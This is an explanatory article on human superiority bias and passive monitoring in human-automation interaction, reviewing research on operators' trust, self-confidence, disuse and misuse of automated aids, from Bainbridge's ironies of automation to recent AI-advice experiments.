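# Human superiority bias and passive monitoring in human-machine interaction

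## What the two obstacles are

Human superiority bias and passive monitoring are two reasons why a person and an automated system often do worse together than they could. Someone with the bias overrates their own judgment relative to the machine's and so rejects good machine output. Passive monitoring is a problem that comes from the job itself. The machine does the work while the person watches, and after watching for long enough, the person has trouble noticing a fault or taking over. Engineers and psychologists have studied both problems for decades in chemical plants, cockpits and laboratory detection tasks.

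An operator is anyone who uses, supervises or can override an automated system, such as a pilot with an autopilot or a factory inspector whose screen shows a computer's assessment beside each product. When computers took over the routine sensing and adjusting in such jobs, operators kept the planning, the monitoring and the handling of emergencies. Researchers call this arrangement supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy, in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a workshop report for the US National Research Council, described it as starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. Passive monitoring is a narrow form of supervisory control in which the operator watches the system without taking part in its decisions or actions. It excludes, for example, the work of a supervisor who keeps changing targets and planning the next batch.

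### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic account of what goes wrong in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants with some examples from flight decks. She describes a designer who thinks people are unreliable and wants to remove them from the system. The designer automates whatever he can work out how to automate and leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks. These include some of the hardest, such as noticing that the automatic controls have gone wrong and then calling someone more experienced or taking over. The operator is kept for the cases the machine cannot handle, but gets little practice because the machine handles everything else.

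An experienced process operator moves a plant smoothly to a new level of output with very few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. Physical skill fades without use, so a formerly expert operator who has only been monitoring may now control the plant like a novice. He will also struggle to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from his own clumsy correction. And he takes over when something is already wrong, which calls for more skill than ordinary running does.

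Knowledge has the same weakness, because people recall best what they use often. They also learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, which classroom teaching cannot replace. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations would not have those skills. Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator who has to intervene suddenly has no time to do this. Later researchers discussed this difficulty in terms of situation awareness, which means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next, and the out-of-the-loop problem, which is the reduced ability of someone who has been watching automation to notice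 its failure and take over.

Drawing on Mackworth's vigilance research, Bainbridge held that even the most motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. The fall in detection over time on watch is now known as the vigilance decrement. Operators therefore need an alarm to alert them to problems, but somebody still has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log does not fix this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

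Bainbridge's most serious objection would hold even if the operator paid perfect attention. The plant has a computer because the computer does the job better than the operator, yet the operator is supposed to check that it is doing the job well, which she called "an impossible task". He cannot follow its decisions in real time, so at best he can judge whether they look acceptable. If human judgment was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear what he should judge them by.

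Bainbridge based this paper on other people's studies and knowledge of real plants rather than on an experiment of her own. She recognised that the problem is smaller where alarms go off all day, because operators there get plenty of practice at diagnosis and control. It is greatest in systems that almost never fail, and she concluded that these may need the most spending on operator training.

One anecdote in the paper points towards the other obstacle. At one automated plant, management had to be present on the night shift, or the operators switched the process to manual. Bainbridge saw this as a matter of skill and status, because monitoring is boring but very responsible work that gives people no chance to keep up the abilities the responsibility demands. That may well be right, but the operators may also have thought that they ran the plant better than the controller did. The anecdote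 doesn't show whether they thought so, or whether it was true.

### Human superiority bias

Both of those things matter, because thinking oneself better than a machine is not in itself a mistake. Human superiority bias means rating oneself against a machine more favourably than the actual difference in performance supports. It is a working label and not a standard term of the literature. As a formula:

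bias = (believed own accuracy − believed machine accuracy) − (actual own accuracy − actual machine accuracy)

Suppose an inspector decides whether each image shows a fault, with help from a machine. She is right 69% of the time and the machine 84%, but she believes that she is right 80% of the time and the machine 75%. She therefore thinks she is 5 points more accurate than the machine, when she is actually 15 points less accurate. The bias is 5 − (−15) = 20 points, of which 11 come from overrating herself (80 against 69) and 9 from underrating the machine (75 against 84). If she has to choose between the two verdicts and always uses her own, she will make about 310 mistakes in 1,000 images, compared with about 160 if she used the machine's.

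A colleague who is right 90% of the time and says she beats the 84% machine by 6 points is not biased, because her claim is correct. This is why the formula includes the second bracket, and why studies that measure only the first can't settle who is biased. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), an experiment on detecting deception with an AI's help, participants who thought they outperformed the model departed further from its scores, though the correlation was a modest 0.34. But participants in the low-accuracy condition were also more likely to think they were better than the AI, which is reasonable when the AI is a poor adviser, so the departures will have reflected both bias and good judgment.

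The size of the bias does not by itself determine what a person will do. If the inspector had put herself at 75% and the machine at 80%, the bias would still be 10 points, but she would rightly prefer the machine. The bias does harm when it is large enough to reverse her ranking of the two. It can also be negative. If she judged her own 69% correctly but thought the machine was right 93% of the time, the bias would be −9. Two errors can also cancel out, so a person who overrates herself and the machine equally scores zero.

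Percent correct is also a crude measure, though it is adequate for stating what the bias is. It combines how well someone tells faulty images from sound ones, which researchers measure as sensitivity, or d′, with how readily they call an image faulty.

The nearest established terms come from research on overconfidence. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), distinguished overestimation (thinking one's performance is better than it is), overplacement (overestimating how well it compares with other people's), and excessive certainty about one's beliefs. Human superiority bias is close to overplacement, except that the comparison is with a machine. The inspector's 11 points are an example of overestimation. *I Can Do Better Than Your AI* (2019) used another term from psychology, "illusory superiority", when discussing users who believe they are smarter than the machine.

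### Reliance, and two ways of getting it wrong

Reliance is a behaviour, distinct from beliefs about the machine. It means acting on the machine's output or letting the machine act. The standard vocabulary for failures of reliance dates from 1997, when Parasuraman and Riley distinguished the use of automation, meaning operators' choice to switch it on or off, from its misuse and disuse. Misuse is overreliance, which can show up as failures of monitoring or skewed decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse, and they gave false alarms as a common cause. They added a fourth term, abuse, for the practice of designers and managers automating functions without regard to the effect on human performance, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product of the automation. Bainbridge described the same result as an arbitrary collection of tasks.

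Disuse is failing to rely on a machine when relying on it would improve the result, and misuse is relying on it when one should not. The inspector who overrules her 84% machine because she thinks she is better is disusing it. She would be misusing it if it were right only 60% of the time and she accepted its verdicts over her own. Disuse persisted as aids got better. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), 127 people did a detection task with and without a diagnostic aid, and their aided performance fell furthest short of the best possible when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest.

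Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, traced misuse and disuse to three kinds of error. Operators may not realise they can choose between the machine and doing the task by hand, they may misjudge how good either option is, or they may knowingly pick the worse one. Only misjudgment involves human superiority bias, so disuse is not proof of the bias. Misjudgment can also produce misuse as easily as disuse.

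Trust is the operator's estimate of the machine's ability, and self-confidence is the operator's estimate of their own ability at the same task. For the inspector, these are 75% and 80%. Some authors define trust more broadly. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See define it as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. They place this attitude between beliefs about the machine and the intention to rely on it. Under either definition, trust differs from reliance, because an operator may trust an autopilot but have no time to engage it.

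Automation bias is following a machine's output instead of checking it. Mosier and Skitka coined the term in 1996 for the tendency to use a machine's cue as a shortcut to avoid gathering and weighing information. The shortcut is often a good one, but it becomes misuse when the cue is wrong and a check would have revealed the error.

### Distrust and deference

People are said both to distrust machines and to defer to them, which is puzzling given these definitions. Lee and See open with examples of each. When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the equipment's potential benefit. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) explains the terms that research on algorithms uses for these tendencies. Algorithm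 aversion is resistance to relying on algorithms even when they demonstrably outperform people, and algorithm appreciation is following the same advice more readily when it comes from an algorithm than from a person.

The two tendencies appear in very similar laboratory tasks. In *A Framework of Automation Use*, Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) compared experiments in which students viewed about 200 photographs of terrain, each for three quarters of a second, and said whether a camouflaged soldier was in the picture. In one experiment, a "contrast detector" indicated whether a soldier was present before the student answered. It was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Students made errors 27% of the time when the detector was wrong and 13% of the time when it was right. Dzindolet and colleagues concluded that misuse outweighed disuse.

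The figures show that the detector's verdicts influenced the students, but they are much weaker evidence that this influence was too strong. A student who adopted every verdict of the 90% detector would err on all the slides where it was wrong and on none where it was right. By this measure she would be an extreme case of misuse, even though adopting every verdict is a sensible policy for anyone who scores below 90% alone.

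In the other experiments, students saw the detector's verdict only after they had answered. At the end, they chose whether to earn cafeteria coupons based on their own performance or the detector's, at 50 cents for each correct decision on ten random slides. Of those who had learned that the detector did far better than they did, 81% still chose themselves. Dzindolet and colleagues attributed the contrast with the first experiment to order, since a verdict offers a shortcut only if it arrives before the student answers. This evidence is indirect, as they acknowledged, because students in the first experiment judged slides one by one, while those in the later ones made a single decision about pay. Low trust was not the usual reason for choosing oneself. In one of the later experiments, only 23% of participants explained their choice by saying that they trusted the detector less than themselves.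 Some wrote that their earnings should depend on their own performance.

What people say about machines does not reliably predict how they use them. Before starting, students in this research expected an automated aid to be right nearly 93% of the time and a human helper 77%. In the group's later study, *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids* (2002), nearly 275 students also reported a preference for automated aids, but they were more likely to disuse an automated aid than a human one. High expectations may contribute to this disuse. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* cites research in which people assume that algorithms perform almost perfectly, then quickly lose trust in them after an error.

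People can also rely too little on a good machine and too much on a bad one. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) had 80 students sort products as sound or faulty, in a task designed so that they would be right about 80% of the time unaided. Half then worked with an aid that was right 90% of the time, and half with one that was right 70% of the time. The first group relied too little on their aid, while the second relied on theirs when they would have done better to ignore it. Telling participants after each decision whether they had been right improved their use of the better aid but did not reduce misuse of the worse one.

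Higher workload also seems to increase reliance on automation in some cases and reduce it in others. Bainbridge quotes Sinaiko's 1972 observation that operators let the computer carry most of the responsibility when loads were light, and overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found something like the reverse in a 1993 flight simulation that Dzindolet and colleagues describe. Participants relied too much on an automated monitoring system when they also had two manual tasks, but not when monitoring was their only task. A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), likewise reports complacency when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. These findings may concern different behaviors. Sinaiko's operators chose to take decisions back from a computer, which may involve a view of who is better. The people in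 the simulator missed failures in a system they had little attention to spare for, and they could do that without comparing their own ability with the machine's.

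## How operators choose between their own judgment and the machine's

An operator choosing between a machine and her own judgment has to estimate how good each one is. She compares the two estimates but does not always choose the option she rated higher. Much of the evidence on this choice comes from two laboratory tasks, running a simulated orange juice plant and searching for camouflaged soldiers.

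### Trust and self-confidence in a juice plant

In experiments published in 1992 and 1994, John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated orange juice pasteurization plant. Participants could run each of its three subsystems by hand or leave it to an automatic controller, and could easily switch between the two. Dzindolet and colleagues, who describe the experiments together, report that participants worked two hours a day for three days. One subsystem failed occasionally, under both manual and automatic control. At the end of each session, participants rated their trust in the automation and their self-confidence in doing the tasks by hand.

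The 1994 paper's main finding was that people's ratings of their trust in the automation and their self-confidence together predicted when they used it. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) gives this result as a simple rule: people use automation when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence, and work by hand when the reverse is true.

The statistical model behind the rule has more in it than that. It appears in Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a doctoral thesis reporting four experiments with the plant. In outline, and leaving out random variation, it is:

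use of automation now = a × (previous use) + b × (trust − self-confidence) + individual bias

The first term in the model is inertia, people's tendency to keep doing what they were doing. The last is a person's standing preference for one kind of control, regardless of her current ratings. The model accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in the use of the three controllers, and Lee confirmed it in a further experiment with different faults.

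Those percentages are high, but they are for the whole model, so they don't show how much the comparison between trust and self-confidence contributes. Someone who used the automatic pump in the last trial will probably use it again in this one, and we can predict that without knowing how much she trusts it. The ratings may also partly result from the choice, because the practice gained from two hours of controlling a pump by hand could raise an operator's self-confidence.

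The standing preferences of Lee's operators matched what they thought about automation in general. Some participants were prone to manual control and others to automatic control. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, describe operators of this pasteurizer plant as leaning towards automatic control on the whole. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, repeated another pasteurizer experiment, by Muir and Moray, with undergraduates. Their participants used automatic control more than manual, unlike those in the original. These findings give little support to the idea that people generally prefer to do the job themselves.

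There is better evidence that people who are already working by hand continue to do so. In *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, Lee and Moray (1992) found that operators switched to manual control when faults made automatic control impossible, but very few switched to automatic when disturbances affected their ability to control the plant by hand. They kept manual control even when it led to a catastrophic failure.

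This looks a lot like human superiority bias. It could also be inertia, or the operators may have had no way to tell that the automation would have done better.

### Why people stay in the mode they are in

Gao and Lee's model separates these possibilities. It is a set of equations for how an operator's preference changes from one moment to the next:

trust now = (1 − s) × previous trust + s × believed ability of the automation

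self-confidence now = (1 − s) × previous self-confidence + s × believed ability at manual control

preference = trust − self-confidence

Trust and self-confidence also fluctuate at random. The number s, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly new information takes effect. The operator switches to automation when her preference rises past a threshold above zero, and to manual control when it falls equally far below zero. Between these thresholds, she stays in the current mode.

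Suppose s is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.27, which are values Gao and Lee used. An operator's trust is 0.9 and her self-confidence is 0.6, so her preference is 0.3 and the automation is on. Then a fault develops, and she believes the automation's ability is only 0.1. After one step her trust is 0.5 and her preference is −0.1. She already thinks she would do better by hand, but she leaves the automation on because −0.1 is not past the threshold. After the second step her trust is 0.3, her preference is −0.3, and she takes over.

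The fault now clears, and she can see that it has. Her trust climbs to 0.6, 0.75, 0.83, 0.86 and finally 0.88. Her preference passes 0.27 only at the last step, so she doesn't switch back to the automation until then. Working by hand for the three steps before that is disuse, even though she rates the automation above herself in those steps and has ranked the two correctly throughout.

The example depends on her being able to watch the automation while she works by hand. Gao and Lee point out that this varies between systems. Air traffic controllers can see how well their radar is doing even when they don't accept its information, whereas people can judge a photocopier's automatic sorter only by using it. In the model, when an operator gets no information about the automation, her opinion of it drifts back towards her initial belief. Someone who starts with a low opinion of the sorter, and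 therefore sorts by hand, won't find out if she is wrong. This may be one way a false belief in one's own superiority lasts. Similarly, a person who always uses the machine never learns how well she would do without it.

Gao and Lee compared the model with data from 24 people who ran the juice plant for 38 four-minute trials, in which faults affected automatic and manual control at different times. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in the four conditions. They then changed one part of the model at a time in the condition with the 79% fit. Removing the lag in trust lowered the fit to 77%, as did removing the initial preference for automation. Removing the threshold lowered it to 6%.

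The reluctance to switch matters far more to this model than slow-moving trust or a standing preference, because the real participants tended to spend all of a trial in one mode or the other, which a model without a threshold can't reproduce. Gao and Lee chose the parameter values partly by searching for a good fit to the same data, so the percentages apply only to these 24 people and don't show that the model can predict how others would behave.

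### How well the comparison predicts use elsewhere

Trust alone is a poor predictor of how much people depend on automation. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, reviewed studies that measured both and found an average correlation of only 0.13. This is what one would expect if people compare the machine with themselves, because an operator may trust a machine a good deal and still think she is better.

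Patton then tested the comparison directly with 155 undergraduates in a simulated warehouse. They matched package barcodes on one half of the screen and dispatched trucks on the other, within three seconds of each truck filling up. An optional alert signaled when to dispatch and was right for 13 out of 15 trucks. After trying the task with and without the alert, participants chose whether to have it for the next block, once in an easy version of the task and once in a hard one.

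The students who never chose the alert rated their self-confidence far above their trust. The gap was smaller among those who chose it once, and smaller still among those who chose it both times. Trust ratings alone distinguished only those who never chose the alert from the rest. The difference between self-confidence and trust therefore tracked the students' choices, as Lee and Moray's work suggests it should, in a new task and with many more people.

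The literal rule, that people work by hand whenever their self-confidence exceeds their trust, matched behavior less well. On the ten-point scales, the students' self-confidence averaged about 6.4 and their trust about 5.4, yet they turned the alert on more than half the time. If everyone had followed the rule, a group with these averages would probably have left the alert off more often than not. Patton also points out that in Wiczorek and Meyer's sorting experiment, people who trusted the aid less than themselves sometimes still used it.

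The scales are probably part of the explanation. A 6 for trust and a 6 for self-confidence need not stand for the same accuracy, so the difference between the ratings can rank people without showing who thinks she is better than the machine. Measuring human superiority bias requires both estimates in the same units, such as percent correct. The alert also left the dispatching to the student, so someone who thought she was the better judge of a full truck could still welcome a reminder while she was busy with barcodes. Finally, the students gave their ratings after making the choice, so the choice may have affected the ratings.

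It also isn't clear that trust and self-confidence are separate quantities, so that one can be subtracted from the other. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* argues that they are probably linked, because self-confidence is strongly associated with ability. In Patton's warehouse, though, self-confidence was only loosely associated with performance. Students dispatched 63% of trucks on time in the easy version and 57% in the hard one, but their self-confidence was much the same in both. An operator who doesn't notice that a task has become harder for her has no reason to revise the comparison, even if it should now favor the machine.

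People may also want help because they are busy. In two further experiments, Patton's participants had to detect hostile ships. How hard they felt they were working influenced how much they used the automation, and so did how their trust in it compared with their self-confidence.

### Misjudging the machine, or knowing better and ignoring it

Dzindolet and colleagues built a general framework around this comparison. They call its outcome the perceived utility of the aid, which is high when the operator thinks the aid is more reliable than she is and low when she thinks it is less reliable. The aid's reliability affects use only through this comparison. If the inspector from the earlier example believes she is right 80% of the time, raising her estimate of the machine from 70% to 78% should not change whether she uses it, but raising it from 78% to 82% should. Dzindolet and colleagues used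 this idea to explain why operators use more reliable machines more in some studies but not in others.

Operators can misjudge their own ability or the machine's. Dzindolet and colleagues expected operators to overestimate themselves, and their students' high expectations of automated aids suggest that newcomers overestimate machines as well. The first mistake makes operators more likely to choose their own judgment over the machine's, and the second makes them less likely to.

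A mistaken comparison is an appraisal error. Knowingly picking the worse option is now usually called an intent error, though Beck and colleagues first called it an action error. The inspector who uses her own verdicts because she wrongly thinks she is more accurate than her machine has made an appraisal error. If she knew the true figures and still used her own verdicts, she would be making an intent error. She would make just as many mistakes, but her human superiority bias would be zero.

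The distinction matters in practice because showing people the real figures can only correct a mistaken belief. Doing so reduced disuse in the group's experiments, but it should have no effect on an operator whose belief is already accurate.

Researchers test for intent errors by telling people how well they and the machine have performed, then letting them choose between the two. Dzindolet and colleagues cite a 1999 experiment by Moes and others in which 67% of college students chose to ignore an automated aid after learning that it had made half as many errors as they had over 200 trials. In the soldier-detection task, the 81% of students who chose their own answers over those of a far better detector had also been told how both had performed. Most of the students in both experiments appear to have made intent errors.

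Experiments that tell students the machine did better are less conclusive than they look, because they don't rule out appraisal errors. A student may not believe the feedback, or may put her own errors down to bad luck, and so still think she is more likely to be right than the machine.

The students' written reasons offer a little insight into their choices. In one experiment, some students learned that they and the aid had made about the same number of errors. Of these, 71% justified relying on themselves by saying that they would not earn more by relying on the aid. They were right, since the two options were about equally good, so their choice was neither disuse nor any other kind of error. It does suggest that people favor themselves when the options are equal. Dzindolet and colleagues suspected that doing so gives people an illusion of control.

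Some participants felt that they should be paid for their own work. When they chose themselves over a better machine, they gave up expected earnings for something else they valued, which is an error only if accuracy is all that counts. An operator who runs a plant by hand to keep up the skills that Bainbridge worried about is making a similar choice, since she may know that the controller would do better today.

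### What people said about aids and what they did

In the three visual detection experiments of *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids*, Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) found a general bias towards relying on oneself, which fits the framework well enough. The students also said they preferred automated aids but disused them more than human ones, which is harder to reconcile with the framework. If perceived utility drives use, students should have used the aid they rated more highly more often.

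Dzindolet and colleagues explained the mismatch by assuming that people have a "perfect automation" schema, a belief that machines are almost never wrong. On this account, people initially expect too much of a machine, so they give its mistakes more weight than a person's and end up underrating it.

A sense of fairness can't easily explain the mismatch. In the earlier experiment with written reasons, 44% of students with a human aid said they relied on themselves because they felt morally obliged to, compared with 17% of those with an automated aid. If that feeling had decided their choices, students would have disused human aids more than automated ones.

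The schema is a plausible explanation, and it would make much of the disuse of machines a result of appraisal errors. But the researchers used it to explain results they already had. A direct test would measure each student's estimate of the machine before and after its errors, to see whether the estimate falls further than the errors justify. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* provides a partial test, reporting that people's trust in automation drops more after a failure than it rises after a success. Some asymmetry is reasonable, however. If a machine is supposed to be right 95% of the time, a failure is more surprising than a success and is stronger evidence about whether that claim is true.

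### Competing with the machine

In American folklore, John Henry was a railroad worker who raced a steam drill. In *Effects of Human—Machine Competition on Intent Errors in a Target Detection Task*, Beck, McKinney and colleagues (2009) used "John Henry effects" to mean an unwillingness to use automation that comes from competing with it. They expected operators to be more unwilling the more personally invested they were in doing the task unaided.

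To test this, the researchers told operators how many errors they and an automated device had made at detecting targets. "Self-reliant" operators then chose between their own performance and the device's. "Other-reliant" operators chose between another person's performance and the device's, so they had a much smaller personal stake in the choice. If people went only by the error counts, it should not matter whose performance they were comparing with the device's.

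Personal investment did matter. The self-reliant operators more often rejected the machine when it was the better choice (disuse) and less often relied on it when it was the worse one (misuse). They leaned towards the human option in both cases. If personal investment had only made them careless with the numbers, both kinds of error would probably have increased.

Beck and colleagues took the result as strong support for John Henry effects and intent errors. It is good evidence that people treat their own performance differently from someone else's, but there are at least two other explanations. People may be more hopeful about themselves than about a stranger with the same error count, and expect to do better than the count suggests. That would be an appraisal error and a real case of human superiority bias. Or they may want their results to reflect their own work, as some of the coupon-earning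 students did, without feeling any rivalry towards the device. Asking operators to predict how many errors each option would make from then on would separate these explanations more clearly.

### From students to trained operators

Most participants in these experiments were students who had spent a few minutes or hours on a task with no serious consequences. A control-room operator has years of practice, may have to answer for an accident, and has probably formed her view of the automatic controller over hundreds of shifts.

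*I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (2017), a survey of research on trust between people and autonomous systems, describes a study in which pilots used more automation than students did but reacted in much the same way when its reliability changed. If this holds more widely, laboratory work with students is a fair guide to how people adjust when a machine gets better or worse, but a poor guide to how much they use it in the first place, which seems to depend on what they are used to. The 81% who chose their own judgment in the soldier-detection task should therefore not be read as an estimate for airline crews.

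Training may also weaken the inertia in Gao and Lee's model. Patton describes a 1995 study by Harris and colleagues in which people with seven hours of training changed the level of automation more often than newcomers did, perhaps because switching took them less mental effort. The study had only 10 participants, so it is only weak evidence.

The effect of higher stakes is harder to predict. Dzindolet and colleagues reasoned that people work harder when failure would be costly and therefore rely less on the machine, which could make disuse the main problem in combat. They mention interviews in which Gulf War soldiers said they had turned off their automated systems. Yet the same report predicts that larger rewards or penalties would have reduced disuse in the student experiments. These predictions conflict unless some further condition explains the difference, and none of the experiments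 varied the stakes. The soldiers' reports don't resolve the conflict either, because a soldier may turn off a system that performs worse than he does or one that he wrongly believes performs worse.

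## Why people overrate themselves against a machine

The inspector in the earlier example both overrated her own accuracy and underrated the machine's. These mistakes have different causes. People are often poor judges of their own performance on hard tasks, and they can draw the wrong conclusions from the errors they see a machine make. Either mistake alone can produce human superiority bias, and correcting one may not reduce the other.

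### Overestimating one's own skill

The Dunning-Kruger effect, the best-known finding about self-assessment, is that people who do badly at a task tend to overestimate their performance the most, while people who do well often underestimate theirs slightly. Kruger and Dunning argued that recognizing a wrong answer to a logic question takes much the same skills as answering it correctly. If so, people who do badly at a task may be the least inclined to take a machine's advice, even though they need it most.

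*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) reports an experiment that looked for this pattern in 249 online workers. Participants read a short argument and answered a multiple-choice question about it, such as which of four statements would most strengthen it. They first answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer and could change their own. They did this in two batches of six questions, with four more questions in between, and earned £0.10 for each correct decision. The researchers set the advice to be right on four of the six questions in each batch. After each batch, participants estimated how many of their final answers were correct.

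In the first batch, 101 people overestimated their score. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 32% of the time, compared with 53% for people who had estimated their score accurately. When their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they accepted the correction 27% of the time, compared with 58% for the accurate group. They ended up with 45% of their answers right, while the accurate group got 61%. Anyone who had copied the AI every time would have got 67%. These results led He and colleagues to conclude that people who overestimate themselves rely too little on AI.

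Part of this result comes from how overestimation was measured. Participants estimated their final scores, and rejecting good advice lowers a final score. Suppose two people both expect to get four questions right. One copies all the AI's answers, gets four and counts as accurate. The other ignores the AI, gets three and counts as an overestimator. They made the same estimate and ended up in different groups only because one took the advice. Asking people to estimate their scores on the answers they gave before seeing any advice would have avoided the problem.

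The overestimators also often gave up correct answers. When they were right at first and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer only 27% of the time, compared with 67% for people who underestimated their score. We would expect people who overvalue their own judgment to be good at resisting bad advice. These figures are rough because nobody could see more than two such cases in a batch, but they suggest that many overestimators were bad at telling a good answer from a bad one, whether it was theirs or the AI's.

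The groups did not differ significantly in how much they said they trusted the AI, so the overestimators don't seem to have had a particularly low opinion of it. But a trust questionnaire doesn't measure how many questions people thought the AI would get right, so we can't tell from the experiment how many of them believed they were better than it. He and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Schaffer and others, in which people who said they knew a task well trusted an intelligent assistant more than others did but relied on it less. This would be expected if familiarity raised their self-confidence more than their trust.

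### A tutorial with uneven effects

About half of the participants received a tutorial on the four middle questions. It gave the correct answer to each question and, if a participant had answered incorrectly, explained why the correct answer was better. The AI's advice was wrong on two of the four, so participants could see that the AI was fallible too.

He and colleagues then looked at the 87 people who had misjudged their score in the first batch and taken the tutorial. Their estimates were off by an average of 1.67 questions before the tutorial and 1.14 after it. Those who had overestimated themselves improved from 46% to 51% correct, a change small enough to be due to chance. Those who had underestimated themselves fell from 73% to 55%.

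The researchers suggest that the tutorial may have given underestimators the illusion that they were better than the AI, or made them reluctant to follow it by exposing its mistakes. Neither explanation fits very well with how often these people took the AI's advice. They switched to its answer in 47% of disagreements before the tutorial and 48% after it, but after the tutorial they followed it on the wrong questions more often.

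Luck could account for much of the change. People who beat their own estimate on six questions will often have had some good luck, and overestimators some bad luck, which may not carry over to the next six. Both groups moved towards the overall average of 57%, as would be expected even without a tutorial. The improvement in people's estimates has the same weakness, because the analysis included only those whose estimates had been wrong the first time. A fairer test compares everyone who took the tutorial with everyone who didn't, and it showed no significant effect on accuracy in the second batch.

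So the experiment is weak evidence that correcting people's view of themselves changes how well they use advice, for better or worse. It also raises a concern about telling people only how well they did. If someone learns that she is better than she thought, but learns nothing about the machine, she will rate herself higher relative to it. This corrects her view if she had underrated herself relative to the machine, but creates a bias if she had underrated both.

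### Judging a machine by its easiest mistakes

The bias also includes underrating the machine. Madhavan and colleagues found one cause in a 2006 study of target detection, *Automation Failures on Tasks Easily Performed by Operators Undermine Trust in Automated Aids*. When an aid made errors on targets that participants found easy, they trusted it less and disagreed with it more, even on the difficult targets, where they needed help.

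This is a sensible way to judge a person. A colleague who misses something obvious will probably miss something subtle too. But different things may be difficult for a machine. A detector might miss a soldier standing in plain view because the light is unusual, and still be very good at finding camouflaged ones.

An operator can also overrate herself because she can see only some of the errors. Suppose she and a machine each judge 50 easy images and 50 hard ones. On the easy images, she makes 1 mistake and the machine makes 5. On the hard images, she makes 20 and the machine makes 10. The machine is better overall, with 15 mistakes to her 21. But without feedback, she can be sure who was right only on the easy images, where the machine makes five times as many mistakes as she does. She can therefore conclude that she is the better judge without being prejudiced against machines.

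People may also blame the machine when the two do badly together. Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer found that people who made decisions with the help of an automated system tended to blame bad outcomes on the system more than on their own limitations. People often can't tell from the outcome of a shared decision who was at fault. If an operator lowers her opinion of the machine after each failure but not her opinion of herself, her bias will grow even when most of the failures are her own.

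The perfect automation schema that Dzindolet and colleagues proposed would make all of this worse, but the evidence for it is mixed. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues ran an experiment with a simulated medical X-ray task in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* (2023) because recent findings had contradicted older ones.

### Against machines, or in favor of oneself?

An operator may reject a machine's advice because it comes from a machine or because it isn't her own opinion. Researchers can test which by seeing how she responds to advice from another person.

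In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors* (Merritt, Sinha and colleagues, 2015), participants screened X-ray images with simultaneous advice from an automated aid and what they believed was another person. They heavily underused both. If they had objected only to machines, they should have made good use of the human adviser. Their behavior looks much more like a preference for their own judgment.

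Among people who relied on advice at all, those who liked the aid more than the human adviser shifted their reliance towards the aid during the first half of the task. In the second half, neither liking nor trust was significantly related to whose advice they followed. However, the two advisers sometimes contradicted each other, which might lead a reasonable person to discount both. People with a single adviser may discount its advice less.

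Research on advice from other people also favors the self-preference explanation. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) cites findings that people who are confident in their own abilities are less likely to ask others for advice. The competition experiment by Beck and colleagues also favors this explanation, because operators were more willing to choose the machine over a stranger's performance than over their own.

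A general preference for one's own opinion can't be the whole explanation, though. In a study by Dzindolet and colleagues, students underused automated aids more than human ones, which suggests that some of them also objected to machines in particular. Most likely, people discount most advice in favor of their own opinion, and in some settings discount a machine's advice a little further.

People can also favor humans in general without looking down on machines. In *Human favoritism, not AI aversion* (2023), Zhang and Gosline asked people to rate advertising and campaign texts written by professionals, by ChatGPT, or by the two together. People rated a text higher when they knew a human expert had written it, but not lower when they knew AI was involved. Raters who didn't know the source preferred the AI's texts, and disclosing the source narrowed the gap without reversing it. None of the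 raters were judging their own work. Their favoritism might make people too generous to a human colleague, but it doesn't show that they would overrate themselves.

### People who prefer the machine

Human superiority bias is compatible with algorithm appreciation, the tendency of many people to prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's. He and colleagues trace the term "algorithm appreciation" to work by Logg and others, which compared two advisers. A manager can prefer an algorithm's forecast to a consultant's and still think her own is better than either.

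Automation bias is also compatible with human superiority bias, because people can follow a cue to save effort without having any opinion about who is more accurate. An operator might think she is the better judge and still accept the machine's output at the end of a long shift. But both findings mean that human superiority bias, where it exists, often doesn't stop people from following machines.

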